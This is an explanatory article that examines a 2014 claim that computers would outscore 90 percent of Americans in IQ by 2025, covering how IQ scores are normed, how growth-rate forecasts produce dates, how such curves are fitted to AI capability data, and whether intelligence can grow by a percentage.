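# Robot IQ growth rates and the claim that machines will outscore most people by a given date

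## What is the claim, and what does an IQ score mean?

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that places a person's result on a mental test relative to other people's, with the average set at 100. Psychologists devised such tests in the early twentieth century and use them to diagnose intellectual disability, advise schools and study ageing. Some writers on technology have also assigned IQ scores to computers. By assuming that these scores will rise each year, a writer can project when machines will outscore most people. One projection from 2014 gave the date as 2025.

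### The projection of 2014

In December 2014 the venture capitalist William H. Davidow and the journalist Michael S. Malone published an article on robots and employment in the *Harvard Business Review*. They used the economist Brian Arthur's term "Second Economy" for the part of the economy in which computers do business only with other computers. They argued that its growth replaces workers with intelligent machines, and they expected "hordes of citizens of zero economic value" before long.

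Bernard Marr, a writer on business and data, brought the IQ figures to a wider public in the World Economic Forum's *Is artificial intelligence the biggest threat to jobs?* In his version, computers at the time had an average IQ of 100 and were gaining 1.5 points a year, which would make them smarter than 90 percent of the American population by 2025.

Marr presents this as a supposition. He writes that Davidow and Malone "postulate" it, and his sentence opens with "if computers could be said to have" an IQ of, "say", 100. He mentions no test that any computer took. He is also paraphrasing, so the unit he gives, points, is right only if he reported it correctly. A reader could easily confuse 1.5 points with 1.5 percent, because with a starting score of 100 they give the same increase in the first year and differ only after that.

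Sources also give different figures for the article's conclusion about jobs. Marr attributes to Arthur an estimate that the Second Economy would match the ordinary one in size by 2025 and remove the need for as many as 100 million jobs. A blogger who recommended the article in Daily Kos' *What happens to society when robots replace workers* (2014) quoted a smaller figure, "as many as 40 million citizens of no economic value" in the United States by 2025, and described it as the result of net job losses. The two figures are compatible if the 100 million is a gross count and new jobs offset part of the loss. Either way, a claim about a machine's IQ needs a separate argument before it can support a claim about people's jobs.

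The early discussion left out the IQ figures. Paul Fernhout shared the article on Slashdot, a technology news site, in *What Happens To Society When Robots Replace Workers?*, which drew 628 comments. His summary covered work, wealth and possible remedies. He was most struck that such worries had reached the *Harvard Business Review* at all, since he could trace them back to a 1964 memorandum, and he remarked that those older projections had been slow to come true. The Daily Kos post also left out the IQ figures.

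Marr's text spread them further. It appeared on the Forum's site in collaboration with LinkedIn, and the Forum later ran it again, in collaboration with Smart Data Collective, as *What impact will artificial intelligence have on our jobs?* In both versions, Marr supports the supposition by saying that computers double their processing power every two years or so, which means, he writes, that they are getting a lot smarter. But processing power is a rate of calculation, and Marr gives no rule for converting it into IQ points. Even if each doubling raised IQ by a fixed amount, he would need to know that amount to support the figure of 1.5 points a year. His argument makes an invented rate seem to be based on a real trend in hardware.

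### From answers to a score

The word "quotient" in IQ is left over from an older scoring method. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford–Binet test in the United States, multiplied the result by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. The method fails with adults, because nobody can say what it would mean for a forty-year-old to perform like an average forty-eight-year-old. David Wechsler, whose first test appeared in 1939, popularised the deviation IQ, which all the main tests now use. It measures how far a person's result lies from the average of a comparison group.

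The current American test for adults, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, fifth edition (WAIS-5), came out in 2024. It has 20 subtests, seven of which are used to calculate the full-scale IQ: Vocabulary, Similarities, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights, Digit Sequencing and Coding (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). These seven draw on word knowledge, verbal and visual reasoning, spatial construction, short-term memory and speed. Pearson, the publisher, allows 45 minutes for them.

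To interpret a count of correct answers, you have to compare it with other people's results. Pearson therefore gave the test to a norm sample, the group whose results determine what counts as 100. Between February 2023 and January 2024 it tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. It chose them to match the 2022 census figures for sex, ethnicity, education and region.

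The conversion then runs in two stages. First, each subtest result becomes a scaled score. On the previous edition, as *Comparing Intellectual and Memory Abilities of Older Autistic Adults* sets out, these scores run from 1 to 19, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. (The standard deviation measures spread: in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) The examiner adds up the scaled scores and looks up the total in a table, which rescales it to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Leaving aside the smoothing that goes into such tables, the rule is

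IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

where x is the person's total, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the totals in the person's own age group. Every term on the right except x comes from other people.

In the *WISC-V Score Report*, a sample report for the children's version of the test, a child's scaled scores on the seven full-scale subtests add up to 67. Average scores of 10 on each subtest would total 70, so the child's IQ is slightly below the mean, at 97. The report gives a margin of error from 91 to 103.

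Such margins matter when the claimed growth is 1.5 points a year. Winter and colleagues give the reliability of the WAIS-5 full-scale IQ as 0.97, which is about as high as mental tests go. The usual formula for the standard error, 15 × √(1 − 0.97), gives 2.6 points, and so a 95 percent margin of about 5 points either way, which is more than three years of the supposed growth. Changing the test can move a score even more. In figures from the norming of the KABC-II, an American test for children, one pupil scored 125 on that test, 110 on a Wechsler test and 105 on a third. A reported IQ, whether for a child or a computer, therefore needs to come with the name of the test.

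### Compared with whom?

The choice of comparison group can shift a score by more than 20 points. An 87-year-old with an IQ of 100 has done as well as the average person aged 85 to 90, not the average 30-year-old. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) scored the adults in the WAIS-5 norm sample against the norms for ages 25 to 34. The mean IQ was 101.1 at ages 20 to 24, 97.8 at 45 to 54, and 77.8 at 85 to 90. Speed fell early and steeply, while verbal skill held up into people's seventies.

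The IQ score needed to be "smarter than 90 percent of Americans" depends on the age group used for comparison. When everyone is scored against young adults, a score of about 119 is higher than the scores of 90 percent of people aged 25 to 34, but a score of about 97 is enough for those aged 85 to 90. A computer has no age group, so somebody has to pick one for it. The norm sample also leaves out people under 16, and Pearson excluded people with intellectual disabilities, psychiatric disorders or neurological conditions.

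The comparison group also changes over time. For most of the last century, each generation of Americans outscored the one before on the same questions, by about 3 points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. Old norms become too lenient as a result, so publishers test a new sample and set its average back to 100. An IQ of 100 in 2025 therefore doesn't represent quite the same performance as it did in 2014.

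This drift is a real growth rate in IQ points. Researchers measure it by giving the same people an old test and a new one, with half taking the old one first, and comparing the two mean scores. The American association that sets standards for diagnosing intellectual disability recommends subtracting 0.3 points for each year that a test's norms have aged, or 3 points a decade, and American courts have applied this correction in death-penalty cases. But when 186 people took both the fourth and fifth editions of the adult test, the drift was only 1.2 points a decade, and a second comparison with 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same figure. These results cast doubt on a rate that had looked constant for about a century, though the samples are small, practice on the first test may have affected scores on the second, and the finding does not extend to younger children.

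### Percentiles

A percentile is the share of the reference population that scores below a given result. Because test publishers fit IQ scores to a bell curve, each score corresponds to a percentile:

| IQ | Standard deviations from the mean | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | −1 | 16th |
| 100 | 0 | 50th |
| 115 | +1 | 84th |
| 119 | +1.3 | 90th |
| 130 | +2 | 98th |

Most people score near the average, so a small gain there can produce a large rise in percentile. A rise from 100 to 115 overtakes 34 people in every hundred, while the next 15 points overtake only 14. The 2014 projection could get from the average to "90 percent of the American population" with such a small yearly gain because the two are only about 19 points apart. A percentile is also only a rank, so it does not show how much better the person at the 90th percentile reasons than the person at the 50th.

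### The general factor

An IQ test uses 45 minutes of word definitions, block patterns and number sequences to estimate something as broad as intelligence. The justification is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and statisticians summarise it with a single quantity, the general factor or *g*.

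In the simplest model, a person's result on each subtest is the sum of two parts: a contribution from *g*, which is common to all the subtests, and a remainder specific to that subtest. Each subtest has a loading, which measures how closely it follows *g*. In this model, the correlation between two subtests equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Factor analysis starts with the observed correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them. *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test.

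The same correlations make the total score useful, because they let an IQ separate people by what their subtest results have in common. Suppose seven subtests each have a standard deviation of 3. If they were uncorrelated, a person's high and low results would largely cancel, and the totals would have a standard deviation of only about 8. If the average correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation doubles to about 16, because the same people tend to score high or low across the subtests.

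Psychologists cannot observe *g* directly. They infer it from how scores vary together across many people, because one person's seven results contain no correlation. So *g* describes differences within a population, and whether anything like it exists among machines is a separate question. The statistical pattern is not much in doubt, as Winter, Dale and colleagues report substantial correlations between the subtests of the WAIS-5 and a strong *g* in every factor analysis of the test. The cause of the pattern is less clear. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that Spearman's evidence did not require a single underlying ability, since tests that each draw on many small, overlapping abilities would correlate in the same way.

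Psychologists also disagree about how much weight to give the overall IQ score, because it can hide large differences between a person's abilities. In the specimen report for the children's test, the child's IQ of 97 is correctly labelled "average", but that label describes the child poorly, because they scored 111 on visual-spatial tasks (77th percentile) and 82 on working memory (12th percentile).

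### What the projection assumes

Davidow and Malone's projection, as Marr reports it, assumes that computers have IQs and that the average computer's IQ was 100 in 2014. For a person, an IQ of 100 means a score on a named test equal to the average for a stated age group. Marr names neither a test nor a group, so the figure lacks the information that gives an IQ score its meaning for people.

The claim also assumes that a robot's IQ can grow by a fixed amount each year, with a point gained at 100 equal to a point gained at 115. Test publishers fit their scores to a curve of human results, which doesn't guarantee that each point represents the same increase in ability.

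Finally, the claim assumes that the rate will hold for eleven years. The figure of 3 points a decade for human score drift came from repeatedly testing people, yet the newest comparisons found less than half that rate. Marr cites no measurement for the robots' 1.5 points a year, only the doubling of processing power.

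## How does a fixed growth rate produce a date?

A forecaster needs only a starting score, a yearly gain and a target score to calculate a date. The 2014 projection about computers is simple enough to work through in full.

### The two formulas

In the linear version, the score rises by the same number of points each year:

S(t) = S₀ + g × t

Here S₀ is the starting score, g is the gain in points a year, and t is the number of years. Setting S(t) equal to a target score S\* and solving for t gives the wait:

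t = (S\* − S₀) / g

In the compound version, the score rises by the same percentage each year, so each gain is slightly larger than the last, as with interest on savings:

S(t) = S₀ × (1 + r)^t

The rate r is a decimal, so 1.5 percent is 0.015. Dividing by S₀ and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(S\* / S₀) / ln(1 + r)

It is doubtful that a percentage of an IQ means anything, but the formula gives an answer either way.

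The target score, S\*, depends on the percentage of people the machines must outscore. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, S\* = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves that percentage of people below. For 90 percent, z is 1.28 and the target is 119.2. For 99 percent, z is 2.33 and the target is 134.9.

### The 2014 claim recomputed

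In Marr's retelling for the World Economic Forum, the projection starts at an IQ of 100 and adds 1.5 points a year. The score would have to reach the 90th percentile in the eleven years from December 2014 to the end of 2025.

At 1.5 points a year, a score of 100 rises to 116.5 after eleven years. That is 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, and about 86 percent of people score lower. If the rate was 1.5 percent a year, the score is 100 × 1.015¹¹ = 117.8, which is higher than about 88 percent of people score. Neither calculation reaches 90 percent by the stated date. Linear growth takes 19.2 / 1.5 = 12.8 years to reach it, until the autumn of 2027, and compound growth takes 11.8 years, until the autumn of 2026.

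Either a starting score of 102.7 or a gain of 1.75 points a year would remove the small shortfall. The compound version comes closer to 90 percent, which weakly suggests that the original article gave a percentage and Marr turned it into points.

The assumed rate is five times the Flynn effect, which was 0.3 points a year in data from more than two dozen countries, according to Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* At 0.3 points a year, rising from 100 to 119.2 would take 64 years.

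### Changing the start and the rate

The table shows how many years a machine would need to reach 119.2 from different starting scores.

| Starting IQ | 1 percent a year | 1.5 percent a year | 3 percent a year | 1.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 53.5 | 35.8 | 18.0 | 32.8 |
| 85 | 34.0 | 22.7 | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 11.8 | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| 110 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 6.1 |

These waits give dates from 2017 to 2068 when counted from the end of 2014, and Marr's article gives no reason to prefer one entry over another.

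A gain of 1.5 percent is faster than a gain of 1.5 points when the starting score is 100, but slower when it is 70, because 1.5 percent of 70 is only about one point. From 85, the two take almost the same time.

Errors in the starting score and errors in the rate affect the date differently. In the linear formula, an error in the starting score moves the date by that error divided by the yearly gain. At 1.5 points a year, each point of error moves the date by eight months, however far away the target is. Even a carefully tested adult's IQ has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and the same margin on the computer's starting score of 100 would put the date anywhere from 2024 to 2031.

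Halving the growth rate doubles the time a machine takes to reach the target score. An error in the rate shifts the date more when the machine has more points to gain. If the true gain is 1.4 points a year instead of 1.5, a machine that starts at 100 reaches the target 11 months late, and one that starts at 70 reaches it 28 months late.

The growth rate is also harder to measure than the starting score, because it depends on two scores, each with its own error. Suppose a machine takes an IQ test twice, five years apart, and gains 7.5 points, or 1.5 a year, and that its scores are as reliable as a person's on the current Wechsler test for adults. Each score then has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the gain has a standard error of 3.7 points (2.6 × √2) and a 95 percent margin of about 7.2 points either way. The yearly gain could be anything from 0.06 to 2.9 points. A machine now at 100 could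 therefore take anywhere from six and a half years to more than 300 to reach the 90th percentile.

### Why percentiles move fast in the middle

Most people score near 100, so a machine that gained points at a steady rate would not overtake people at a steady rate. Take one that starts at 70 and gains 1.5 points a year:

| Years | IQ | People it outscores, per hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 2 |
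| 10 | 85 | 16 |
| 20 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 115 | 84 |
| 40 | 130 | 98 |

A machine that starts at an IQ of 70 and gains 15 points every decade overtakes 14 people in every hundred in the first decade. In the next two decades, as it goes from 85 to 115, it overtakes about two thirds of the population. An observer who followed only its percentile would see a slow start, a surge and then a plateau, even though its IQ rose at a constant rate.

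Percentile gains slow sharply near the top. A machine takes 10.4 years to go from the 90th percentile to the 99th, nearly as long as it takes to go from the average to the 90th, but it overtakes only nine more people in every hundred.

The spread of human scores also doesn't show how much work it takes to cross it. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) considers an argument based on an analogy with machines. Breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. Similarly, if harmful mutations account for much of the variation between people, that variation may reveal very little about how hard it is to make a human-level intelligence smarter. The blogger was not fully persuaded, and worried that mutations left too much unexplained. If the argument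 is right, though, engineers might need far more effort for one stretch of 15 points than for another, and it would be odd to expect a fixed yearly gain.

### Three curves through two points

Each formula also assumes a particular pattern of growth. Suppose, for illustration, that the average computer had scored an IQ of 85 at the end of 2004 and 100 at the end of 2014. A straight line through those scores rises by 1.5 IQ points a year, while an exponential curve through them rises by 1.64 percent a year.

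An S-shaped curve also passes through them. The commonest kind is the logistic curve:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The S-shaped curve rises towards a ceiling L. It is steepest at the turning point t₀, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The constant k sets how sharply the curve rises. The table compares several such curves with the other two shapes.

| Curve | IQ at end of 2009 | IQ at end of 2019 | Passes 119.2 in |
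|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 92.2 | 108.5 | 2025 |
| Straight line | 92.5 | 107.5 | 2027 |
| S-curve, ceiling 200 | 92.5 | 107.5 | 2027 |
| S-curve, ceiling 130 | 93.0 | 106.1 | 2036 |
| S-curve, ceiling 120 | 93.2 | 105.3 | 2062 |
| S-curve, ceiling 115 | 93.5 | 104.8 | never |

All six curves fit the two scores perfectly. A third test in 2009 would hardly have helped to choose between them, since they differ by only 1.3 points that year and a good test has a margin of error of about 5 points. Even in 2019, five years into the forecast, they lie within 4 points of each other. The S-curve with a ceiling of 200 is close to a straight line throughout, because its turning point falls at the end of 2014 and a logistic curve is almost straight around that point.

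A straight line and an exponential curve each have two unknowns, the starting score and the rate of gain, so two data points determine either one. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so two points leave one undetermined, and the forecaster can set the ceiling anywhere above 100.

With perfect measurements, a third point would settle the logistic curve as well. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this rarely helps in practice. A logistic curve obeys the equation

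y′ = k × (1 − y/L) × y

where y′ is the speed of growth. While y is small compared with the ceiling L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is nearly y′ = ky, which describes exponential growth. Early data therefore give a good estimate of k and almost no information about L. Past the turning point the position reverses, and new data pin down the ceiling.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate for other S-curves. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even an infinite number of perfect measurements below that level could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

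Forecasters have made this mistake with real data. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues note that by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

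According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this bias worse. The review also reports a view that nobody should trust an estimate of the ceiling before the curve has passed its midpoint. So an S-curve is no safer a default than an exponential, because it tends to predict a halt too soon.

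### Fitting a line to real measurements

Forecasters of AI progress now have more than two data points. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means compound growth at a fixed rate, in this case one doubling about every seven months.

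They then extended the line to a target of 167 hours, a month of working time. Getting there from one hour takes about 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). That is 4.3 years if each doubling takes seven months, or 2.5 years if it takes four.

METR's researchers altered their data at random 10,000 times and recomputed the date each time, which gave an 80 percent interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date could be as early as 2027, but they had little confidence in that rate because it came from only seven leading models. Most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the test tasks resembled real work, neither of which the calculation covered.

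The method is still in use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends METR's trend to a working day, week, month and year. The researchers fit one line from 2019 and another from 2023, and give a range of crossing dates for each target. They describe the dates as an extrapolation that depends on the trend continuing. They also fit the line to older models alone and compare it with later results. This is a fair test of the past trend, but they acknowledge that it cannot validate the future one.

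How steady the growth looks depends partly on the unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equal on a logarithmic chart. They do not dispute the exponential trend, and they point out that METR's method does not assume it, because the method estimates horizons without using release dates.

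The argument over the curve's shape has continued with this richer data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 of METR's leading models and put the turning point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, but they warn that the comparison is only rough because the two fits minimise different kinds of error. They also concede that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

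Ge and colleagues offer a mechanism for exponential growth. If a system's ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, its growth can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving, then level off after the last one. On this account, training models to reason step by step took over as the earlier gains from larger models and more data ran out, and continued exponential growth would need further breakthroughs.

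The mechanism is plausible, but the estimated turning point of June 2025 is weak evidence for it. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. The newest model Ge and colleagues analyzed came out in November 2025, five months after their estimated turning point. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the next model released after their analysis did not follow the fitted curve. One model is not enough to establish the curve's shape, but it is evidence against a slowdown in mid-2025.

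Curves that bend upwards are just as hard to tell apart. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist who blogs as titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

When nobody understands what drives a trend, the Astral Codex Ten blogger suggests using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend that is a years old has a chance of a / (a + x) of lasting another x years. For AI progress since 2019, the chance of two more years is therefore 7/9, or 78 percent. The rule assumes near-total ignorance, and the answer depends on when one says the trend began. A trend needs to have lasted eleven years to have an even chance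 of lasting eleven more, and Marr's rate of 1.5 points a year has no measured history.

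## Can intelligence grow by a percentage?

The compound formula gives a date for any starting score and any percentage, but the date is meaningful only if the score can grow by a percentage. An increase of "1.5 percent" makes sense only on a scale where zero means none of what is being measured, as it does for a bank balance. No IQ score corresponds to having no intelligence, so a percentage increase in IQ does not make sense.

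### Four types of scale

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) sorted scales into four types by how far someone could change their numbers and still use them for the same purpose. A British committee had just spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, and its members still disagreed. Stevens suggested that they were arguing about what counts as measurement.

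| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity | Swapping any labels | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight, absolute temperature |

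Temperature shows why this matters for growth rates. If a day warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the Celsius reading doubles. In Fahrenheit, the reading rises from 50 to 68, or 36 percent. On the absolute scale, which starts at the lowest possible temperature, it rises from 283 to 293 kelvins, or 3.5 percent. Only the last percentage describes the air, because the other two depend on where somebody chose to put zero. Differences can still be compared, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30 on all three scales.

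Test publishers chose the IQ scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 for convenience. They could add 50 to everybody's score and lose no information. Stevens says a ratio scale does not allow this, so IQ is an interval scale at most. He also reserves logarithms for ratio scales, but the compound formula takes the logarithm of one IQ divided by another.

Stevens himself placed IQ lower, listing intelligence scales with the hardness of minerals as orderings that "try to approximate interval scales". But in a later table, from 1959, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, he listed standard scores, which include IQ, among the interval scales, with a question mark after them. He allowed "percent variation" only for ratio scales.

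Whether intelligence can grow by a percentage is still an open question for some psychometricians, the researchers who study mental tests. IQ scores are spaced to fit a bell curve, and nobody has shown that the difference in ability between 100 and 115 equals the difference between 115 and 130. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that his colleagues assume mental abilities are quantities without testing whether they are.

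Statisticians have also objected to the typology. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use Stevens's terms ignore the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Their criticism is a good reason not to forbid averaging IQ scores, which Stevens didn't forbid either, because such averages are often useful. But it doesn't justify expressing IQ growth as a percentage, which is an arithmetic error.

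### The relabelling test

Suppose a machine starts at the human average and its score grows by 1.5 percent a year. After ten years the score is 1.161 times its starting value. Psychologists report the same test performance on several scales, and the table applies the same growth to each.

| Scale | Mean | Standard deviation | Score after ten years | Percentile after ten years | Years to the 90th percentile |
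|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wechsler IQ | 100 | 15 | 116.1 | 86th | 12 |
| T-score | 50 | 10 | 58.0 | 79th | 15 |
| Cattell IQ | 100 | 24 | 116.1 | 75th | 18 |
| Wechsler subtest score | 10 | 3 | 11.6 | 70th | 22 |
| z-score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50th | never |

The number of people a machine overtakes by growing 1.5 percent depends on how the scale is numbered, so the growth rate is not a fact about the machine. On the z-score scale, which counts standard deviations from the average, a machine that starts at the average stays at zero, because 1.5 percent of zero is zero. A machine that starts one standard deviation below the average would fall from the 16th percentile to the 12th as its score "grew" from −1 to −1.16.

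Two of the scales in the table are both called IQ, but they give different scores for the same rank. Mensa, a society for people in the top 2 percent, requires 132 on the Stanford–Binet test or 148 on the Cattell, according to a Fox News article about a technology forecast.

A short formula explains the disagreement. A machine that starts at the mean gains

(mean / standard deviation) × ((1 + r)^t − 1)

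standard deviations in t years. The first bracket is 6.7 for a Wechsler IQ, 5 for a T-score and 0 for a z-score. It depends only on the publisher's choice of labels, and the forecast date depends on it.

### Growth in points

A forecaster can avoid the relabelling test by dropping the percentage. Marr wrote of 1.5 points a year, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. At that rate, a machine goes from the average to the 84th percentile in ten years on every scale in the table. Anyone describing growth in IQ should therefore state it in standard deviations rather than as a percentage.

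Measuring growth in IQ points requires equal intervals, meaning that a point represents the same amount of intelligence anywhere on the scale. Percentiles keep the scores in the same order but space them differently, so two equal rises in IQ, from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130, become a large gain and a small one. The same progress can therefore look steady in IQ points but slowing in percentiles, and test results can't establish which spacing is right.

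The 2014 claim's target is much better defined than its growth rate. If "smarter than 90 percent of Americans" means outscoring them on a named test, it depends only on the order of the scores, so renumbering the scores in the same order wouldn't change the result. Someone could check it in 2025 by giving a machine the test.

### What test models add

Item response theory is the best defence of equal intervals. It replaces the count of correct answers with a model of how people come to answer correctly. In its simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, each person has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both on the same line. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

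P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. One more unit of ability raises it to 73 percent, and a second unit raises it to 88 percent. Each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 for every person and every question, so the model's users can say that a unit means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

The Woodcock–Johnson, an American battery of mental tests, gives scores of this kind. Its scale sets the average ten-year-old's score at 500. Someone whose ability is 10 points above a question's difficulty has a 75 percent chance of answering it correctly, and someone 20 points above has a 90 percent chance. Those are odds of 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, so each 10 points triples the odds.

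The claim holds only if the answers fit the model, and real answers fit it to varying degrees. Frederic Lord, one of the theory's founders, pointed out a more fundamental problem in the 1970s. Stretching the ability scale and adjusting the curves to match leaves the predicted answers exactly the same. The equal intervals therefore come partly from the decision to measure ability in log-odds, which is sensible but not required by the data.

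The model doesn't supply a zero either, since the 500 on the Woodcock–Johnson is set by convention, like the 100 on an IQ test. It does, however, offer a way to give percentage growth a definite meaning. If the forecaster reports e^θ instead of θ, "10 percent more able" means 10 percent better odds of answering each question correctly. Growth of 1.5 percent a year would be slow on this scale, since a machine with an even chance on some question would need 74 years to reach a 75 percent chance. The compound version of the 2014 claim takes a machine from the average to the 90th percentile in 12 years, so its 1.5 percent must refer to growth in something other than e^θ.

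### Measures with a true zero

Some measures support percentages, such as METR's time horizons, which are lengths of time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many sets of test tasks, does not, because its zero is arbitrary. There are also two proposals for measuring intelligence itself.

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen studied intelligence by measuring reaction times. In a typical experiment, a person rests a finger on a button and, when one of several lights comes on, moves to press the button beside it. People take longer to react when there are more lights to choose from, and those with higher IQs tend to react faster and more consistently. Jensen argued in *Clocking the Mind* (2006) that psychology could use these times instead of scales that only rank people, because a reaction time has a true zero. Going from 400 to 300 milliseconds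 is a 25 percent reduction regardless of how other people perform.

That supports claims about speed, such as that people slow down by a certain percentage between two ages. Extending such claims to intelligence is harder. The correlations between IQ and a single measure of reaction time mostly lie between −0.2 and −0.5, so reaction time accounts for at most a quarter of the differences between people. A ratio in one quantity also doesn't carry over to another just because the two are correlated. For example, a twelve-year-old is three times as old as a four-year-old but typically only about 50 percent taller.

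In machines, reaction speed has no link to intelligence. A cheap light sensor with a switch reacts hundreds of times faster than any human, but nobody would call it hundreds of times more intelligent. Marr's appeal to processing power has the same weakness.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed a measure in 2007 that refers to no human being at all. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

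Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment (a game, a maze, a market), and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

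Under this definition, "10 percent more intelligent" means that the weighted sum of an agent's rewards is 10 percent higher. The agent can be scored without comparing it to an age group or a norm sample. The definition shows that an absolute measure of intelligence is conceivable, at least in theory.

Nobody can calculate the number, though, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment, so researchers have to estimate it by sampling simple environments. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can give even a simple agent almost the highest possible score. An agent that does nothing still scores above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. The measure also has a maximum, so even on this measure intelligence could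 not grow by a constant percentage forever. An agent at half the maximum that improved by 1.5 percent a year would reach it within 47 years.

### An IQ of 10,000

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has forecast an artificial intelligence with an IQ of 10,000. In slides that SoftBank (2015) published, he compared that figure with an average IQ of 100, Einstein's 190 and Leonardo da Vinci's 205. Total Telecom (2017) reported that, in a speech in Barcelona in February 2017, he said he expected computers to reach 10,000 in 30 years. The Japan Times (2017) reported that he expected a single chip to do so.

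To rise from 100 to 10,000 in 30 years, a score would have to grow 16.6 percent a year, eleven times the rate in the compound version of the 2014 claim. It would gain about 1,400 points in the last year alone. Son gave no starting score for computers, and if they began below 100, the rate would have to be higher.

The predicted IQ of 10,000 is stranger than the growth rate, because it lies 660 standard deviations above the mean. The horizontal axis on Son's slide runs from 55 to 145 in steps of 15. At one centimetre per step, it would have to extend 6.6 metres to the right of the average to reach 10,000.

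IQ scores become meaningless long before that, because they express a rank among people and there are only so many people to rank against. The current Wechsler adult test has a norm sample of 2,020 people, and the best of a group that size would score about 149. The best of all 8 billion people alive would score about 195. A computer on the 16.6 percent path that had an IQ of 100 at the time of the Barcelona speech would have passed 195 in the middle of 2021, and its scores for the remaining 25 years would not compare it with anyone.

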